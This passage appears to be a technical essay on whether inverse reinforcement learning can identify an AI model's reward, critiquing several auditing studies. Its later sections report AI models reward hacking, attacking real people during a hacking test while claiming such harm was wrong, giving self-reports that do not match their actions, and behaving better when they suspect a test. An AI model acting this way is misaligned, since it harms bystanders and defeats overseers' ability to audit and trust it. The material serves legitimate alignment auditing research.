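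These are the best results so far against known rewards, but retraining can't show which of several rewards is the true one. According to the formula for the trained model, every reward that fits perfectly produces the same model if the original model and the penalty are the same. Beigi and colleagues accept this ambiguity, saying that their method doesn't need the exact reward, only one that explains how training changed the model.

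They also broke the inferred reward into interpretable features and looked for those behind known faults, such as padding answers or refusing harmless requests. Penalising these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This step requires perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of each fault, so some of the information comes from people who already know what the fault looks like.

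### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues applied Bayesian IRL to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text. The features stay fixed, and the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and the same variance. The likelihood is the formula for pairs given earlier, with a fixed constant α in place of 1/β.

For each prompt, they generated two responses of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), one from a baseline model and one from a copy trained to avoid toxic text. They divided the pairs into five equal batches and updated the posterior one batch at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next batch. They repeated the study with a reward for helpfulness. The table shows the results for two sizes of Llama, an openly available language model.

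| Result | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the detoxified model's response to the baseline's | 75% | 77% |
| Gap between average rewards for toxic and non-toxic text | 1.325 standard deviations | 1.821 standard deviations |
| Preferred the more helpful model's response | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Even the true reward would score below 100% in the first row, because the baseline models often write harmless text too. They produced toxic text only about 12–26% of the time on a fixed set of high-risk prompts.

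The calibration figures are harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.053 for the smaller model's pairs. But each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 75% implies a Brier score of at least 0.06. The accuracy and the Brier score therefore can't describe the same probabilities. The paper rescales some probabilities before scoring them, which may explain the difference.

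### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues' main evidence that they reduced non-identifiability is that the posterior narrowed with each round. They measure its width with the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. For the smaller Llama model, the log-determinant was −196 when they fitted the reward in a single round and −897 after five rounds.

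The use of rounds can't explain this difference by itself. If *D*₁ to *D*₅ are the five batches and θ is the set of weights, then

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\ldots,D_5)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\cdots p(D_5\mid\theta).$$

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the batches arrive one at a time or all at once, so the two fits must have differed in their data, their optimisation or the error in their approximations. Bou and colleagues do not state how much data or how many optimisation steps the single-round fit used in this comparison. Elsewhere they describe 3,000 steps for a single fit and 3,000 for each of the five rounds, so the sequential fit may have had five times as many. We can't tell from this which difference mattered.

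The change is also smaller than it looks, because the log-determinant adds up contributions from all the weights. This Llama model represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each number, a difference of 701 means the typical standard deviation was only about 16% smaller.

The same arithmetic affects the comparison between model sizes. Bou and colleagues take the larger model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign that its reward is easier to identify, but that total is spread over 4,096 features. If the prior standard deviation was 1 for both models, the typical reward weight's posterior standard deviation was about 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one, so the larger model's reward weights were less certain.

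A narrower posterior can also hide complete ignorance. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a distribution that treats every weight as independent of the others, which saves a lot of computation. Suppose there are only two weights, θ₁ for the penalty on an insult and θ₂ for the penalty on a swear word. Each has a normal prior with a variance of 1. Insults and swearing always occur together in the data, so the data measure only θ₁ + θ₂. Let *k* be the precision of that measurement, which grows as the observer collects more pairs. The exact posterior variance of each weight is

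$$\frac{1+k}{1+2k}, \quad\text{which approaches } \frac12.$$

The factorised approximation, which leaves out the correlation between the weights, gives

$$\frac{1}{1+k}, \quad\text{which approaches } 0.$$

This is how uncertain we would be about the penalty for insults if we already knew the penalty for swearing. The table shows what happens as *k* grows.

| Precision *k* | Variance of each weight, exact | Variance of each weight, factorised | Variance of θ₁ − θ₂, exact | Variance of θ₁ − θ₂, factorised |
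|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |

The difference θ₁ − θ₂ determines whether the model would rather write a polite insult or a friendly message full of swear words. The data contain no information about this difference, so its exact variance stays at 2. But its variance under the approximation is close to zero, as if we knew the difference almost perfectly.

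An exact calculation would not make the log-determinant a good test of identifiability either. In this example, the exact log-determinant is −log(1 + 2*k*), which falls without limit even though one direction always remains at its prior. The factorised version falls faster, to −9.2 instead of −5.3 when *k* is 100. (Dividing these data into five rounds gives the same factorised variances, so the example doesn't explain the gap between −196 and −897.)

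In fact, if the optimisation reaches its best fit, this kind of posterior must contract in every round. For each weight, the new variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}+\alpha^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_i)^2.$$

Here Δφᵢ is how much the two responses in pair *i* differ on that weight's feature, and *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that the trained model's response has the higher reward. No term in the sum can be negative, so no variance can grow. The posterior would still contract if we chose which response in each pair to label as the trained model's by coin toss. It would probably contract faster, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the two responses have equal reward. Under this model, an expanding posterior would only show that the optimisation had not finished, although Bou and colleagues treat it as a warning of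 conflicting evidence.

### Narrower but further from the truth

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried another way to narrow the set of possible rewards. They looked for *failures*, pairs of responses that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and required a larger gap between the two scores. They proved that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit, and concluded that the distance from the true reward can't increase.

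This conclusion doesn't follow, because a smaller set may exclude the true reward. In the insult example, if the true reward gives two responses nearly equal scores, a rule requiring a large gap between them will exclude that reward. Patel and colleagues' results include such an increase. The table compares standard IRL with two versions of their method on a known toxicity reward. The F1 score measures how well each inferred reward classifies text, with 1 being perfect. The distance from the true reward is 0 if the inferred reward matches it up to scale and a constant, and 2 if the two are opposites.

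| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| With failures chosen by the method itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| With failures chosen using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The reward that classified text best was the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text contradicts these figures by describing it as the closest. The version that used toxicity labels was the closest, but its F1 score was slightly lower than standard IRL's. Those labels are outside evidence about the reward, whereas the self-chosen failures come from the same pairs as before.

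Patel and colleagues also report that models trained on their inferred rewards produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. An auditor who saw only the classification and retraining results would conclude that the method had come closer to the true reward than standard IRL.

### What the Alignment Auditor did establish

Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline model on the average inferred reward from each round's posterior and compared the results with training on the true reward. The first-round reward led to *reward hacking*, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the model wrote coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as with the true reward.

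This is a harder test than classifying pairs, because training searches for high-scoring text, including text that neither model would have written. But we can't credit the narrower posterior for the improvement, since training used only the average reward, not the posterior's width. The first-round reward came from a fifth of the pairs and the second-round reward from two fifths, so the simplest explanation is that the first round had too little data. That is a problem of practical identifiability, which more pairs can solve. But more pairs of the same kind would not separate insults from swearing if the two always occurred together.

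The posterior was also useful for flagging unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its distance from the training data. Their model makes a high correlation likely, however. With independent weights, the variance of the reward for a text *o* is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2,$$

where φⱼ(*o*) is the value of feature *j*. They standardised the features so that ordinary text has values near zero. Unusual text therefore gets a high variance even under the prior, before the observer has seen any pairs.

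High variance in the inferred reward can still be a useful warning if it comes from the form of the model. In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which responses came from those prompts. They measured success as the probability that an affected response gets a higher score than an unaffected one, so guessing would give 0.5. The variance of the reward scored 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.63–0.70 for the average reward and 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity classifier. This is good evidence that an auditor can use the variance to detect when the inferred reward is being applied to text unlike its training data. The variance doesn't show which of two features the model's reward depends on if those features always occur together in the training data.

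### Which priors did these studies use?

Two other Bayesian studies had no true reward to check their results against. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapted Chan and van der Schaar's method to data in which people chose between two responses. Its aim was to find a better reward for training a model, so its posterior describes people's preferences rather than a trained model's reward function. On three datasets, the inferred reward agreed with 62–75% of people's choices, compared with 59–70% for a standard method.

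Cai and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a prior. In one experiment, they removed both the prior and the term that keeps the reward consistent with the model's choices. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.5 percentage points. Because they removed both at once, the experiment can't show how much of this loss came from removing the prior. It also doesn't compare one prior with another.

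Murthy and colleagues studied commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using a uniform prior on the weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative. The list of three goals may matter more here than the prior. If a model avoided the word "terrible" only because it was trained to avoid harsh words, the analysis would have to attribute this to one of the three goals.

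| Study | Known true reward | Explicit prior on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | None |
| Cai and colleagues | None | Yes, removed only together with another term |
| Patel and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | None |
| Bou and colleagues | Toxicity classifier and helpfulness model | Independent normal, equal variances |
| Murthy and colleagues | None | Uniform |
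| Beigi and colleagues | Five reward models | None |

None of these studies repeated its inference under a second prior. For Bou and colleagues, this would have taken fairly little computation, since they needed only to refit the weights. Their equal prior variances also depend on a choice of units, because they standardised every feature first. In the insult example, suppose the data show that the two penalties add up to 2. With equal prior variances, the posterior mean is 1 for each. If the prior variance for insults is three times that for swearing, the means are 1.5 for insults and 0.5 for swearing. Both sets of means fit every pair equally well, but the second gives half the penalty to a friendly message that contains a swear word.

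Bou and colleagues suggest that future work could improve identifiability with a prior that favours sparse rewards. But as in the two-room building, such a prior would imply only that one of the two penalties is probably zero, without showing which one.

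## What further data would identify the reward?

A new kind of observation can identify a reward when more observations of the old kind cannot. In the example of insults and swear words, the variance of the difference between the two penalties stayed at 2 however many pairs the auditor collected. But the auditor of a language model can write new prompts. If some of them produce polite insults and friendly messages full of swearing, and these measure the difference with a precision of 10, the variance falls to about 0.1. Adding the second calibration target similarly identified the cancer model's parameters.

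For an agent that plans ahead, the observer can watch how it behaves in a second environment or with a second discount factor.

### A second building

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward of a soft-optimal agent up to a constant. They assume that each action in each state has the same reward in both environments, and that the observer knows both policies. The formula for *r* then applies twice:

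$$\log \pi_1(a\mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] \;=\; \log \pi_2(a\mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

The observer doesn't know *v*₁ or *v*₂, but the two sides of the equation must be equal for every action in every state. With 100 states and five actions, that gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns. Two environments are different enough if these equations leave only a constant undetermined.

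In the two-room building, we already have the log-odds of heading for B after the wire swap, 1.8*D* − ln 4. An observer who sees the agent head for B with probability *p* in the rewired building can therefore solve for *D*:

$$D = \frac{1}{1.8}\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln 4\right).$$

A different rewiring shows more clearly why this works. Suppose the electrician disconnects the buttons, so every press leads to each room half the time. The agent can no longer affect its future, so if it still prefers its usual button, it must value the press itself. It would press that button 80% of the time if it cared only about buttons and 50% if it cared only about rooms. In the original building, a press brought both an immediate reward and a better future, and we could infer only their sum from the agent's behaviour.

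Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two reward functions. With the original wiring and a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that cares only about buttons still presses its usual button 80% of the time, but one that cares only about being in room B does so 68% of the time, because the reward for being in the room comes one step later.

### Did the reward stay the same, and what is it attached to?

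The formula for *D* relies on two assumptions that the observer has to check. The first is that the agent's reward did not change between the two buildings. The second is that the reward depends only on the room and the button pressed, so pressing Y in A is worth the same wherever it leads. The reward could instead depend on the move, such as going from A to B, whichever button causes it. The table shows what the observer could conclude for each kind of reward if it did not change between buildings.

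| Heads for B after the swap | If the reward belongs to buttons in rooms | If the reward belongs to moves |
|---|---|---|
| 80% from both rooms | *D* = 1.54, so only rooms matter | Fits, but *D* could be anything |
| 50% from both rooms | *D* = 0.77, so both matter | No reward fits |
| 20% from both rooms | *D* = 0, so only buttons matter | No reward fits |
| 70% from A, 55% from B | No reward fits | No reward fits |

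If the reward belongs to moves, the swap only relabels the buttons. The agent will head for B 80% of the time whatever *D* is, so the second building adds no information about *D*. This doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do under another wiring. But if its discount factor later falls to 0.5, an observer who wrongly concluded that *D* was 1.54 would predict 68%, when the agent might still head for B 80% of the time.

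The new policy provides two numbers, one for each room. The observer needs only one of them to find *D*, so the other serves as a check that can show an assumption is wrong, as it does in the last row of the table. With 100 states and five actions, there would be 301 such checks, but a change in the reward can still pass them. Suppose an agent cares only about pressing its usual buttons, then comes to care just as much about pressing the opposite ones instead, at the moment the electrician swaps the wires. It will look exactly like an agent that always wanted to be in room B.

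This is a realistic worry for trained systems. An agent that doesn't know about the swap will keep pressing its old buttons, so it will seem to value the buttons even if it values the room. Developers could train it further in the new building, but Brown and Young found that further training can change what an agent values. It would be better to use an agent that can learn the new wiring from a description or observation, then restore the old wiring and check that the old behaviour returns.

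Changing the discount factor raises the same problem. If developers train two agents with different discount factors, they can't assume that both learned the same reward.

### Which environments are different enough?

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into a test that a computer can run. They put the coefficients of *v*₁ and *v*₂ into a matrix with one row for each action in each state. For the original and swapped buildings, it is

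$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 1 & -0.9\\ 0 & 0.1 & -0.9 & 1\\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0\\ -0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix (its number of independent rows) is one less than its number of columns. Here the rank is 3 and there are 4 columns, so the two buildings identify the reward up to a constant. Watching the original building twice would give a rank of only 2. The same test works for three or more environments.

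Rolland and colleagues also show that, in a given environment, policies for two discount factors identify the reward if and only if a single policy would identify a reward known to depend only on the state. This method therefore also fails in the alternating day and night rooms.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the observed policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose the observer knows the original policy exactly and the agent heads for B 80% of the time after the full swap. Then 100 presses give *D* with a standard error of about 0.14. A building with a 1% fault also passes the test, but it would take about a million presses to reach the same precision. If the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities, a tiny error could make two identical buildings seem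 different enough to pass.

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that changes independently of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market in many economic models. An agent might get a reward of 5 whenever it rains. Because the agent can't affect the rain, this reward adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't change the agent's choices. The observer can predict those choices without knowing about the reward until the agent gains some control over the variable. A trading system that wanted share prices to rise might behave like one that didn't care about them until it controlled enough money to move the market.

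### Learning from deadlines

Under some conditions, behaviour in one environment is enough to identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal agents with a fixed deadline and a reward that doesn't change over time. If the outcome of every action is certain, the agent's behaviour always reveals the total reward of each path from a given starting point, up to a constant. Whether it also reveals the reward for each action depends on how varied the paths are.

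Two presses are enough in the two-room building if the observer can watch many runs that start in A. At the last press, the agent has no future to plan for, so its choices reveal the immediate reward for each button. The first press shows how much more the agent values making its last press in B than in A. An agent that cares only about being in B would head there 80% of the time with the first press and 50% with the second.

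Shehab and colleagues give a fast test for this kind of identifiability. In a grid of 25 squares with a 15-step deadline, the agent's behaviour identified its reward up to a constant, but it no longer did when they removed the option to stay on the same square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the agent then has to alternate between black and white squares, which causes the same problem as the day and night rooms.

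Deadlines are much easier to change than discount factors, since an operator can tell a language model how many steps it has left. However, changing the deadline can't show whether the agent values buttons or moves. If the agent still heads for B 80% of the time with its last press, it may value the button or ending in B, so the forecast for the swapped building is still either 20% or 80%.

Kim and colleagues also give an example in which behaviour reveals almost nothing about the reward. If every action leads to a completely random state, an agent that gets 10 more reward in one state than in any other acts exactly like one that gets the same reward everywhere. The disconnected buttons have this effect, so an observer can use them to learn the value of the buttons but nothing about the value of the rooms.

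### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn a lot about an agent's reward, even if the agent never makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues credit Amin and Singh with showing in 2016 that, if the reward depends only on the state, an observer can use suitably chosen environments to identify it up to scale and an additive constant.

Suppose a perfectly rational agent likes room A least and room B most, and we want to know where a third room, C, falls between them. We can give the agent two buttons, each of which sends it to a room permanently. The first sends it to C. The second sends it to B with probability *q*, and otherwise to A. If we set the value of A to 0 and B to 1, the agent chooses C whenever C is worth more than *q*. If it chooses C when *q* is 0.5, we can try 0.75 next. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices give the value of C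 to within 0.001.

This is far more efficient than waiting for informative choices to occur naturally. But it requires control over the agent's world, and the agent must understand the machine and believe it works as described.

### Preferences and language

Giving the agent a choice it never faces in the original building can also reveal what its ordinary behaviour leaves open. For example, we could let the two-room agent press its usual button once, in whichever room it prefers, and then end the experiment. If the reward depends on which button is pressed in which room, the log-odds of choosing room B equal *D*. An agent that cares only about buttons would choose B half the time, and one that cares only about rooms would choose it 82% of the time.

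Language can rule out many possible rewards at once. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm how people wanted it to hand over a mug of coffee. If a person demonstrates by curving the arm around a laptop, they might want to protect the laptop or keep the mug close to themselves. If they also say "Stay away from my laptop", a language model can mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The method then penalises any reward that changes when the irrelevant numbers change. It doesn't delete those numbers, because the language model may have marked the wrong ones.

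When the instruction was only "Stay away", another language model generated possible meanings by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Hwang and colleagues used 242 simulated preferences, each giving five features, such as distance from the laptop, a positive, negative or zero weight. Their method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

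These are good results, but the simulated instructions described the reward truthfully, and a person teaching a robot usually wants the robot to understand. An auditor who asks an AI system about its own reward can't assume that the system will answer truthfully or that it wants the auditor to understand.

In a recent test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. From the attacks alone, an observer can't tell whether such a model doesn't mind harming people, or does mind but has convinced itself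 that its targets aren't real. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its answers didn't reliably match what it did.

### Tests that the model recognises

The theorems about several environments require the observer to know what the agent does in every state. For a language model, every possible prompt is a state, so no set of tests can cover them all. Testers can try to choose prompts for which the likely explanations predict different behaviour, but each new explanation, like the battery charger in room B, may need a new test. Some of the most important situations, such as a real chance to disable human oversight, are too dangerous to create, so testers have to simulate them.

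This only works if the model behaves the same way in the simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

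Models sometimes act on the possibility that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this quick experiment as very tentative.

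The effect can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. An auditor therefore can't correct for test recognition with one standard adjustment.

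Developers could at least publish how much evaluation awareness changes each model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's review found signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

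In IRL terms, a model that recognises tests has a larger set of states, because being in a test is part of the state. Its behaviour in tests may therefore reveal nothing about its rewards elsewhere. Suppose the two-room agent normally heads for B 80% of the time after the swap, but only 20% of the time when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test runs. The testers will see it head for B about 22% of the time and infer that *D* is 0.08. They would be very confident that it cares about almost nothing but buttons, and would mispredict its behaviour in normal use.

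Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem, as long as the model doesn't misclassify ordinary use as a test. They also contain many unstaged changes of environment. But they can't show what a model will do in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

### Acting without knowing the reward

An operator doesn't always need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which data from several environments are enough to find the best policy in a particular new one, even though several rewards still fit the data. If the remaining rewards lead to different predictions of what the agent will do, the operator can look for an action that is acceptable under all of them.

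Suppose room A contains delicate equipment. The agent makes one press a day and does $200 of damage if the press takes it to A. Apart from any effect on this damage, swapping the wires would save the owner $50 a day. A lock that keeps the agent out of A would cost $60 a day. The owner has only watched the agent in the original building. The table shows the average daily cost of each option, including the $50 saving lost if the wires are not swapped.

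| Option | Agent cares only about rooms | Agent cares only about buttons | Worst case in the identified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old wiring | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Swap the wires, no lock | $40 | $160 | Almost $200 |
| Swap the wires, lock room A | $60 | $60 | $60 |

If the owner can't accept an average cost above $100 a day, keeping the old wiring and using the lock are both acceptable, whatever the agent's reward is. All the rewards in the identified set predict the same behaviour under the old wiring. The lock makes the agent's preferences irrelevant, and it is cheaper. Assuming that all rewards lie between −1 and 1 would not change the decision, since the worst case without a lock would still be about $176.

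Guarding against the worst case wastes $20 a day on the lock if the agent cares only about rooms. An owner who is 90% sure of that, and gives buttons the other 10%, would expect to pay $52 a day without the lock and $8 more with it. For an AI system, the lock might mean withholding a permission, and the operator would lose the useful work that the system could have done with it. That loss can become very large if the operator takes every reward in the identified set seriously, because some of them make almost any permission look dangerous.

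We can also calculate what a better observation would be worth. If a test in the rewired building could show whether the agent's reward depends on rooms or buttons, the owner would need the lock only if it depends on buttons. The expected cost would fall to 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $60 = $42 a day. The test is therefore worth up to $18 a day to an owner who would otherwise install the lock, and up to $10 a day to one who would otherwise take the risk. It is worth less if the agent might recognise the test.
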